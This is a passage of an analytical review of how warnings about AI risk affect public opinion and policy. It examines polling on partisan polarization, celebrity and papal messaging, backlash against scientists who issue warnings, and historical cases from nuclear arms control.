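These were small focus groups without random assignment, and the second round had new participants and a partly rewritten script. Engagious had also dropped an argument that AI makes people "dumber" and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. But the result fits the experiments by Brodeur and Lyons, where what people heard mattered more than who said it. It also counts against the idea that speaking contrary to one's own interest is enough to persuade people. Some conservatives may have thought the executives were advertising,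 or simply disliked them.

So people probably give some credit to a speaker who has made a sacrifice, but no one has shown that this makes a warning about AI more persuasive. Researchers could easily test this by attributing the same warning to an employee who resigned and lost his shares, one who resigned and kept them, or one who stayed, and showing a fourth group the warning without attribution. They would need about 4,400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference in concern. They should also interview participants again a month later, because the advantage of a trusted source can fade, as it did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.

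### What fame adds

The best evidence on fame comes from outside the four technologies. Oprah Winfrey's support for Barack Obama is probably the clearest case of a celebrity changing what people did. Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore (2013), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, measured her local popularity by the circulation of her magazine and the sales of books she had recommended. In the 2008 Democratic primaries, Obama did better in places where she was more popular, and they estimated that she brought him about a million votes. Both candidates belonged to the same party, so voters could not simply follow the party label. A warning about AI more often has to compete with views people already hold about government and business.

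*When Celebrities Speak* (2019), by Vivi Alatas, Arun Chandrasekhar and colleagues, reports an experiment on Twitter in which 46 Indonesian celebrities and organisations agreed to send out messages promoting vaccination at random times. The researchers separated the effect of a celebrity's endorsement from that of the celebrity's reach by using the way Twitter displayed shared messages, which showed only the original author and the last person to share. If a celebrity wrote the message and a fan shared it, the fan's followers saw the celebrity's name. If an ordinary user wrote it and the celebrity shared it before the fan did, the fan's followers saw only the names of the ordinary user and the fan.

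People were much more likely to like or share the message when they could see that a celebrity had written it. Citing a source made them less likely to share it. The evidence that the campaign changed beliefs about vaccination was only suggestive.

Leonardo DiCaprio spoke about climate change when he accepted an Oscar in February 2016. Eric Leas and colleagues (2016), in *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy*, found that Google searches for "climate change" rose by 261 per cent that day and stayed above their usual level for four more days. News coverage did not clearly increase. This is good evidence that a famous person can make people look something up, but search data don't show whether those people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

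Attention may be the main thing campaigners need from celebrities. Carnes and Henderson (2025), in *Attention as a Key Barrier to Mass-Marketing Experimentally-Validated Messages*, studied a campaign that mailed the public cards about climate change with messages that had worked in survey experiments. The cards did not change key attitudes. In a survey, the same cards changed attitudes, but only if participants had to pay attention to them.

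AI campaigners have run into the same obstacle. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, had received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid an established YouTuber to make with it drew 1.6 million. This kind of fame can bring the message to more people, but they may not believe it any more than if they had heard it from ControlAI.

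### Two encyclicals

A pope has both a huge audience and moral authority. Pope Francis gave his warning on climate change and the environment in *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, released in June 2015. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Nan Li, Joseph Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) used surveys of Americans from before and after the encyclical's release. People who had heard of it were no more worried about climate change overall. Liberals who knew of it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who knew of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who were caught between the Pope and their politics tended to see him as a less credible source on climate.

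Comparing people who had heard of the encyclical with people who hadn't is imperfect, because those who follow the news closely are more divided on climate anyway. *The Francis Effect* (2015), by Edward Maibach and colleagues, was more positive, reporting that 17 per cent of Americans, and 35 per cent of Catholics, said the Pope's position had influenced their views. But this influence was self-reported, and the survey followed his visit to the United States that September. In an experiment by Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017), Americans who saw a photograph of Francis were more inclined to call climate change a moral issue than those who did not, but that is not the same as being more worried about it.

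On this evidence, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, probably had at most a small effect on national opinion. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports that he compared the AI race to the Tower of Babel and warned that it concentrates power and weakens truth. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic. If half of them heard about the encyclical and one in ten of those who heard became worried about AI as a result, national concern would rise by one percentage point.

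Leo had an advantage over Francis, because Americans were less divided by party on AI in 2026 than on climate in 2015. He was also popular. OSV News reports an Economist/YouGov poll, taken in the week after the release, that put his net favourability at plus 37 points and Trump's at minus 17. The poll also asked about the pace of AI, but one reading taken after the encyclical can't show what it changed. Nor can the polls that Jason Husser, who directs the Elon University Poll, cited when he said that parts of the letter resonated with many Americans. The main one dates from April, a month before the release, and found that many people in North Carolina already disliked data centres and wanted limits on AI in schools (Herald-Star, 2026).

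The best available test is the Annenberg panel, because the encyclical came out between its two rounds of interviews in 2026. People's expectations of AI's impact on the country barely changed between rounds, so the encyclical probably did not make the public more pessimistic by more than a few points. However, the question was a general one, and the panel's published results do not show whether Catholics moved differently from everyone else. Catholic policy experts told Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, that the letter was shaping conversations about AI in Congress. They have an interest in thinking so, but a pope can influence a few dozen Catholic legislators without measurably changing public opinion.

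Leo's standing also depended on matters other than AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 78 per cent of American Catholics had a favourable view of him around the time of the release, down from 84 per cent in 2025. Favourability was 84 per cent among Catholics who leaned Democratic and 72 per cent among those who leaned Republican, according to Hertzler-McCain (2026), in *Survey*. The Pope and the President had already clashed over the war in Iran that spring. In an April poll about the war by YouGov (2026), 48 per cent of Americans agreed more with Leo and 28 per cent with Trump and his vice president, JD Vance. Among Democrats the split was 85 to 4. Many Americans therefore had good reason to see Leo as Trump's opponent by the time he published his warning about AI, and that kind of impression moved people in Kahan's experiment.

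## Polarization and backlash

In the spring of 2023 American conservatives were at least as worried about AI as liberals, but by September 2026 they were much less worried than liberals. A warning can open a gap like this if people judge it by whose side the speaker seems to be on, as participants did in Kahan's experiment with fictional experts. A warning can also provoke a backlash, in which the speaker loses credibility, opponents organise, or opinion moves the other way.

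### How the American gap reversed

Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,415 adults online from 9 to 15 May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google but before the extinction statement. According to the Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick (2023), 70 per cent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's voters. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, even with only 1,000 voters on each side. Business Insider described these answers as belief in an "existential threat", a stronger claim than that AI could threaten humankind. Business Insider also reports that 32 per cent of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI is dangerous, compared with 24 per cent of other Christians. Evangelicals vote mostly Republican,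 so religion may explain part of the gap between Trump and Biden voters.

In 2023, YouGov found that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end the human race. In September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. Liberals became the more concerned group because their concern rose by 19 points, while conservatives' concern fell by only one.

Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report Pew surveys that asked whether people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 51 per cent in June 2025, while the share of Republicans fell by nine points after 2023. The table lists these results with later ones. The groups differ from row to row, so only the rows with the same question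 show a trend.

| Date | Question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI could threaten humankind | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) |
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% (Democrats) | 59% (Republicans) |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% (Democrats) | 50% (Republicans) |
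| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% (Democrats) | 37% (Republicans) |
| June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the United States will be negative | 41% (Democrats) | 36% (Republicans) |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% (Democrats) | 29% (Republicans) |
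| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% (Democrats) | 54% (Republicans) |

The parties were level in mid-2025. That October, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, though its sample of 403 people could have been too small to detect a modest one. The gap on extinction had probably begun to open by the following winter, half a year before Jacob Coxon resigned, when YouGov asked 2,177 people about any technology that might end humanity.

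### What could have opened the gap

Under Zaller's theory, the first explanation for the gap is what party leaders say. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and embraced the AI industry, and in September 2026 he opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report. Republicans who follow him would hear that AI is a race to win, while Democrats who distrust him would hear that he has let the companies do as they like. Control of the government may matter even without these messages, since people have more reason to fear a powerful technology when the other party is in charge of it. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In Pew's surveys, Republicans were also the more worried party throughout Biden's presidency. If a Democrat wins in 2028 and the gap narrows or reverses,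 the explanation based on control of the government will look much stronger.

It doesn't explain everything. Democrats' concern about AI in daily life rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while their own party held the White House. Democratic politicians also took up the subject late. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, describe an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X from accounts linked to 21 possible presidential candidates. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled between January and October 2026. These politicians seem to have followed their voters. They talked mostly about data centres and phone bans in schools, which would not teach anyone to fear extinction. (Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for tech regulation, commissioned the analysis.)

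Voters also had not settled on which party they trusted more with AI. Four September polls gave three different answers. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gives Democrats a significant advantage, and Mills and Curi cite a YouGov poll that also favoured them. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would do better. Partisan cues this weak can divide people, but probably not by 17 points on their own.

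Dislike of technology billionaires might have changed liberals' views independently of what politicians said. According to The Washington Times (2026), the two parties' supporters viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, and two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. This timing is consistent with a reaction to Elon Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump and worked in his administration in 2025. But the same article reports that 35 per cent of Democrats had grown more positive about AI in the past year, which is hard to reconcile with so large a drop. Distrust of the companies' leaders also extends beyond one party, since 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in them in the September Quinnipiac University Poll.

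In the Engagious focus groups, it was liberals who found the AI executives' warnings fairly convincing. That result counts against the simplest form of this explanation, because if liberals feared AI out of dislike for its owners, one might expect them to discount the owners' warnings too. They may instead have taken the warnings as admissions that AI is dangerous.

Liberals can also be more suspicious of AI than conservatives for reasons that don't involve American billionaires. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) scored Britons' views of eight uses of AI from −3 (all concern) to +3 (all benefit). People on the right scored seven of the eight higher than people on the left did, with the largest gaps on deciding who gets welfare payments (0.8 points) and police use of facial recognition (0.7). People on the left cared more about fairness.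 The differences were fairly small, and ideology alone can't explain the reversal in the US, since American liberals already cared about fairness in 2023, when they were less worried than conservatives.

Data centres are easier to rule out as a cause of partisan division over AI. Between the two rounds of its 2026 panel, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. Republicans moved at least as far, so the parties ended slightly closer on the issue. Pessimism about AI's effect on the country did not rise in either party. Data centres may have angered supporters of both parties at the companies, but they had not divided them over AI by mid-July.

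The warnings may have caused the latest part of the widening. The gap on a technology ending humanity was nine points in the winter, and the gap on AI doing so was 17 in September. But the wording changed between the two YouGov polls, and one compared Democrats with Republicans while the other compared liberals with conservatives. Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown within weeks, which made them a partisan argument to the public, so even a real widening would be hard to attribute to Coxon rather than to him.

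Most plausibly, liberals and conservatives were already moving apart on AI before the September warnings, because liberals had been growing uneasy for years and Trump's alliance with the industry gave them another reason to worry and conservatives a reason to relax. Familiarity may also have calmed conservatives. YouGov (2026) found in March that 28 per cent of very conservative people used AI regularly, compared with 18 per cent of very liberal people, and regular users are less pessimistic about it. However, this may be because worried people avoid using AI.

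### Agreement on the remedy

The parties disagree less about regulating AI than about how dangerous it is. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in the February and March survey, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By the summer the figures were 80 and 58 per cent. The centre also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Trump on eight issues. The share of Democrats who thought so exceeded the share of Republicans by 65 points on AI regulation, a very large gap but the smallest of the eight, and by 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

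The AI Policy Institute, an organisation that favours regulation, has found even closer agreement. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans backed the institute's proposed guardrails. The institute also found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans favoured a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. A pollster that campaigns for regulation may choose wording that favours its position, but Fox News, which has no such stake, got similar results. Balara (2025) reports that eight in ten voters, including majorities in every group, preferred careful development to a race with China. Balara also reports that by the following May nearly eight in ten called federal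 regulation urgent.

American conservatives used to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it, according to research from 2021 to 2023 cited by Sippy and colleagues. The focus groups suggest how people can hold both views. Conservatives told Engagious that they mistrusted bureaucracy and disliked "more regulation" as an idea, but they grudgingly accepted particular rules, such as a switch to turn AI off in a crisis.

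Agreement between the parties breaks down over competition with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to the September Politico poll split over whether it would be acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. People who warn about AI can therefore find support for testing in both parties, but if they call for a slowdown, they face the objection that the US could fall behind China, which appeals mainly to Republicans.

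The organisers of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence had tried to prevent such a split by recruiting signatories from both sides, but the gap on extinction opened anyway, apparently within months. The signatories may have kept it smaller than it would have been, or they may have had no effect, and polls can't show which. Showing randomly chosen Republicans the statement with and without its conservative names would be an inexpensive way to find out, but nobody seems to have done this.

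### Can balanced information divide people?

Kahan and colleagues' 2009 article in *Nature Nanotechnology* suggests that people may divide over a technology even without leaders to follow. They randomly assigned about 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew almost nothing about nanotechnology, to two groups. One group gave their opinion of its risks and benefits immediately, while the other first read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks.

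Among those who read nothing, opinion did not differ much by cultural outlook. Among those who read the paragraphs, people who favoured both hierarchy and individual freedom saw more benefit, and people who favoured equality and community saw more risk. Reading had no clear effect on average opinion because the groups moved in opposite directions, so a national poll could miss this kind of shift.

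The result is strong evidence against the idea that people will come to like nanotechnology as they learn about it. It is weaker evidence about the effects of warnings, because they are rarely balanced or anonymous.

The same team got a similar result in 2010 with arguments about vaccinating girls against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. No independent team seems to have repeated the nanotechnology experiment. The political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen came closest in 2011, when they found that people judged new facts about carbon nanotubes and GM food in light of the opinions they already held. Larger studies suggest the opposite. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) gave Americans evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found that people who disagreed with the evidence still moved slightly towards it. The two findings could both be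 true, because Guess and Coppock used one-sided evidence on familiar issues, whereas a balanced text on a new subject may let readers pick the half that suits them.

GM food is hard to explain with any theory in which outlook alone divides people. It raises questions about nature, corporations and risk similar to those raised by nanotechnology and climate change, yet in Pew's 2016 survey about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats thought it was worse for health. American party leaders never made it a partisan issue. Farm-state politicians in both parties supported the crops, and Congress passed the 2016 labelling law with votes from both parties. Most people also kept eating GM food without thinking about it, as Kahan had argued. In Britain, the Conservative leader called for a halt in 1999 while the Labour prime minister defended the technology, roughly the reverse of what an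 American would expect. The side a party takes on a new technology seems to depend a good deal on who is in office.

### Lost credibility

The chemist Linus Pauling faced a public backlash for opposing nuclear tests. Three weeks after he delivered a petition against them to the United Nations in January 1958, *Life* magazine announced on its cover that Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, "refutes 9,000 scientists". Senators on the Internal Security Subcommittee suspected that communists were behind the petition. In 1960 the subcommittee summoned Pauling twice and demanded the names of people who had helped collect signatures. He refused because he feared that they would lose their jobs, and the subcommittee did not carry out its threat to charge him with contempt. *Life* called his 1963 Nobel Peace Prize "a weird insult from Norway", and he soon left the California Institute of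 Technology, where colleagues and trustees had long disliked his politics.

Pauling's defenders could reply that the subcommittee attacked the petition's organisers without addressing its argument about fallout, which did not depend on who collected the signatures. Teller made a better scientific objection, that the harm from tests was small next to natural radiation, but Pauling's point was that a tiny risk spread over billions of people can still mean many deaths. The damage to his reputation is clear among senators, editors and colleagues, but unknown among the public because nobody seems to have polled Americans about him. Support for a mutual test ban did not depend on him.

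Some criticism of Carl Sagan's warnings about nuclear winter had a scientific basis. He announced the theory in a Sunday magazine nearly two months before *Science* published the calculations, and in 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be much milder. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across South Asia, but it did not. The following year the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him. His defenders note that about a hundred scientists had examined the nuclear winter work at a closed meeting before he published, and that Thompson and Schneider still expected serious harm to agriculture. The vote is also hard to attribute to the nuclear winter warning, because Harvard had refused him tenure in 1968, before he had said anything about the subject,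 when he was known for popular writing on planets. The academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal in 1994.

Attacking someone who issues a warning can also spread the warning. In 1999 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found Arpad Pusztai's rat experiment badly flawed. Although the flaws mattered to scientists, newspapers mainly covered his suspension.

These cases can't show how often scientists lose the public's trust by advocating, since people remember the ones who got into trouble. Two experiments give better evidence. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist, with versions ranging from reporting a finding to urging a particular policy. His credibility stayed high in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for more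 nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists generally did not change. Advocacy itself did little harm, and the drop may reflect dislike of nuclear power or surprise at hearing a climate scientist support it.

Floyd Zhang (2023) surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and told some of them that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to ask for its articles on Covid vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and hardly anyone changed their mind about either candidate, so the endorsement had no visible benefit. *Nature*'s editors answered that silence would also have been a choice when a president was undermining science. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't dispute the loss of trust. The experiment probably overstates the total loss, because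 most Trump supporters never hear about *Nature*'s endorsements.

Together, the experiments suggest that a scientist can call for action on AI without losing many listeners, but that backing a candidate is much riskier. The 2023 extinction statement proposed no policy, so it was unlikely to drive many listeners away.

### Campaigns against the warnings

AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors were among the first to criticize the pause letter, replying within days. The letter had cited their paper on the dangers of language models. They argued that the letter exaggerated what AI could do, and that talk of future minds drew attention away from companies already exploiting workers and spreading biased systems. The best reply is that extinction headlines did not distract readers in Hoes and Gilardi's study from present harms, though they might still distract officials.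 Many early signatories also worried about those harms.

Others suspected the signatories' motives. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, compared them in June 2023 to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of American Prohibition. Baptists wanted alcohol banned out of conviction, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they profited from illegal sales. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect their companies from competitors. The accusation had some basis, since Altman had recently asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models, and a rich company can obtain a licence more easily than a new one.

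The charge does not fit everyone. Hinton and Bengio had no company to protect, and Coxon gave up shares. Some of the companies also opposed rules when legislators proposed them. Andreessen and LeCun had interests of their own, since licensing would have threatened start-ups and Meta's practice of giving its models away. A motive can be a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

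Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Some of the ads against him were about his former employer's work for immigration enforcement and hardly mentioned AI safety, perhaps because the sponsors knew that voters agreed with him on that issue. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group led by two former congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat. Backing candidates from both parties may limit the kind of damage that *Nature* suffered among Trump supporters.

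Engagious tested an optimistic script against the one in favour of safety rules, and participants found most of the optimistic script weak. They did not believe that AI would lengthen lives, make the economy boom or solve its own demand for energy. The argument about China did better, especially among conservative men, some of whom worried that American rules would bind only Americans. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is the best answer to that worry. The result matches the Politico poll.

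### Opinion moving the other way

A warning backfires, in the strict sense, when it leaves the people who hear it less worried than they would have been. The most likely example in the AI polls is the nine-point fall after 2023 in Republicans' concern about AI in daily life. But the warnings were about extinction, and conservatives' concern about extinction stayed at 44 or 45 per cent. A backlash against the warnings should have lowered that concern first. Trump's enthusiasm for AI and growing familiarity with chatbots explain the fall better.

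The findings about conservatives who had heard of Pope Francis's encyclical and people who missed *The Day After* are no firmer evidence of backlash. In a large set of experiments published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter corrected false claims on 52 political issues, and the corrections almost never made people believe the falsehood more. Correcting a fact is different from predicting a disaster, but if backfiring were common, it should have appeared on some of those issues.

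In a better-known example, Monsanto, the American company that sold GM soya, spent about £1 million in the summer of 1998 on newspaper advertisements to reassure the British public about GM food. That autumn Greenpeace obtained and published a memo in which the company's pollster, Stanley Greenberg, wrote that support for the technology was collapsing. The advertisements may have alerted people who had not known they were eating GM soya. Pusztai's interview and Prince Charles's first article came out in the same months, so Greenberg's polling could not show which of the three had reduced support.

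## Tracing policy: nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and nanotechnology

Historians and political scientists use minutes, letters, diaries and testimony to reconstruct how officials reached a decision, because polls can't show whether a warning changed the law. They call this process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals.

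Collier classifies such evidence by how strongly it can confirm or eliminate an explanation. Suppose a minister bans a chemical a month after a famous chemist's speech against it. The speech can have prompted the ban only if it came before her officials drafted the ban. Collier calls this a hoop test. An explanation that fails it is eliminated, but one that passes may still be wrong. A diary entry in which the minister writes that the speech changed her mind would be a smoking gun. It would confirm the explanation, but its absence would prove little, since ministers rarely write such things down. A colleague's recollection twenty years later would be weak evidence, which Collier calls a straw in the wind. The strongest kind, which he calls doubly decisive, confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but historians seldom find it.

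For each decision, it matters whether officials would have decided differently without the warning, and whether the warning reached them directly or through a worried public.

### Civilian control of atomic energy

On 3 October 1945 Congress received the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had written and President Truman had endorsed. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, who could be a serving military officer. Anyone who broke the commission's security rules could go to prison for ten years. Andrew May, who chaired the House committee, allowed one day of hearings.

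Younger scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, organised against the bill within days. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) follows their campaign through their own correspondence, and *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) retells it more sceptically. The scientists lobbied legislators, found allies in the League of Women Voters and the unions, and won a second day of hearings on 18 October. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that the committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun to overhaul the bill. Truman withdrew his support that autumn, and the Senate never debated the bill. The campaigners acted against the advice of their more famous colleagues J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who had signed a telegram endorsing it.

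Some officials had their own reasons to stop the bill. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the War Department had sent it to Congress without clearing it with the government's budget office. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre. Truman's adviser John Snyder gave him a critical analysis of the bill, but largely repeated the scientists' arguments. Snyder faulted the bill for neglecting peaceful research and thought a good bill would rest on scientific expertise. Without the protests, May's committee would probably have sent the bill to a vote in October, and officials with doubts would have had much less time to act on them.

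Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill in December, after his committee had spent weeks learning nuclear physics from scientists. On 1 February 1946 Truman wrote to McMahon that the commission should be "composed exclusively of civilians". In the letter, which the Truman Library (1946) has published, he said that since October he had had the advantage of "additional technical information and expressions of public opinion" from the hearings. This is strong evidence that both influenced his position, though a president writing to a committee chairman has reason to be polite about the hearings.

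On 16 February news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and letters to Congress supporting McMahon's bill fell to a trickle almost overnight. Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to examine everything the commission did. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, took the matter to Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, who wanted to limit the military's role. With Eisenhower's backing, Hogness and Vandenberg agreed on a weaker board that dealt only with military uses. The House later voted to put an officer on the commission, and TIME reported that senators led by Vandenberg held out until the House backed down. Public support had helped to defeat the first bill, but civilian control survived the spy scare mainly because a few powerful men agreed with the scientists.

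The scientists' success came with strict secrecy. Under the Act that Truman signed on 1 August 1946, atomic information was restricted unless the commission chose to release it. The maximum penalty for deliberately leaking it was death, compared with thirty years in prison under the bill the scientists had defeated.

### International control

The scientists cared more about international control, which they had first tried to achieve by persuading officials. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) recount that in 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before an arms race could begin. He failed, and Churchill wanted to lock him up. A group at Chicago led by James Franck made the same argument to the War Department in 1945 and also failed.

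After Hiroshima, officials became far more receptive to scientists' proposals for controlling atomic weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals between July 1944 and June 1946, starting with Bohr's. By the fifth, the American government was drafting plans similar to the scientists'. According to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*, a State Department advisory board followed Oppenheimer in recommending an international authority that would own most of the world's atomic industry. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, sent the plan to the secretary of state in March 1946. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations, with added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union responded by proposing to ban the weapons first and discuss inspection later, and the talks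 were deadlocked by 1948.

The warnings therefore influenced American policy, through an insider whom the younger scientists had distrusted the previous autumn. They failed because the scientists had no comparable ally in Moscow, where Stalin had in August 1945 ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. More public support in the United States could hardly have changed that. Albert Einstein's letter appealing for $1 million to educate Americans about the atom is dated 11 December 1946, half a year after the Soviet reply. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) criticises the scientists for naively assuming that informed citizens would act, but a larger mistake was probably to think that American citizens were the ones who had to act.

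### The 1963 test ban

In August 1963, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Most Americans had favoured a mutual ban for years, so their support alone does not explain the treaty's timing.

The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives much of the credit for limits on nuclear testing to the worldwide movement against it. He shows that Eisenhower and his officials complained in private about the damage that tests were doing to America's reputation abroad. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), puts more weight on contacts between scientists. American and Soviet physicists met at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, and worked on ways to verify a ban. Evangelista argues that such ideas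 could have a large effect in the Soviet Union, because a scientist who persuaded the leader did not also have to persuade a legislature. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* also describes scientists as essential to limiting tests, though the association campaigns for such limits.

Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one again in September 1961. Khrushchev rejected both offers but accepted in the summer of 1963. American public opinion had no direct influence on him. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China was becoming open. Warnings about fallout can't explain the timing, since they were much the same in 1963 as in 1959.

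Warnings about fallout may explain what the 1963 test ban treaty covered. A ban on atmospheric tests ends most fallout, and when Kennedy presented the treaty on television he spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood. He also said that the loss of even one life should concern everyone, which was close to Linus Pauling's argument. But verification problems also explain why the treaty exempted underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union could each detect an atmospheric test from outside the other's territory, but they could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell a buried explosion from an earthquake. Both explanations predict the same terms, so the terms don't favour either one.

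Some evidence suggests that individual messengers mattered. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, the main American group against nuclear testing, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he had suggested reviving the partial ban to the minister in charge of the programme. If he remembered correctly, a Soviet insider may have done more for the treaty than Pauling's 9,235 signatures. But Sakharov's is the only account of that conversation, and he could not know what else Khrushchev was hearing.

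Without the scientists, the West might not have offered an atmospheric ban as early as 1959, because few officials would have thought fallout worth a separate treaty. The effect was real but smaller than the campaigners had wanted. After the treaty, the United States carried out more tests than it had before, all of them underground.

### The freeze, nuclear winter and Ronald Reagan

The House of Representatives passed a weakened nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected one that October. Reagan opposed the freeze throughout, and the superpowers never agreed to one.

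Wittner argues in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the administration adapted its arms control policy to the public mood while it fought the antinuclear movement. In November 1982 Reagan charged that "Soviet agents" had instigated the freeze campaign. But the conservative organiser Terry Dolan complained that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration", which Wittner considers an exaggeration. Dolan's complaint is useful evidence because he was hostile to the campaigners and had no reason to flatter them, though he did have a reason to alarm his donors.

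Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) is the most systematic study of this question. Knopf argues that protest can push a government towards negotiation by threatening its chances at the next election, by changing the balance among politicians, or by giving officials ideas or arguments to use inside the government. He concludes that the freeze movement helped bring the Reagan administration to talks on long-range weapons in 1982, sooner than it would otherwise have gone. The influence through Congress is the easiest to see. In 1983 several moderate Democrats voted for Reagan's MX missile after he promised to be more flexible in the talks. Needing those votes gave Reagan a reason to negotiate even if he thought the freeze dangerous.

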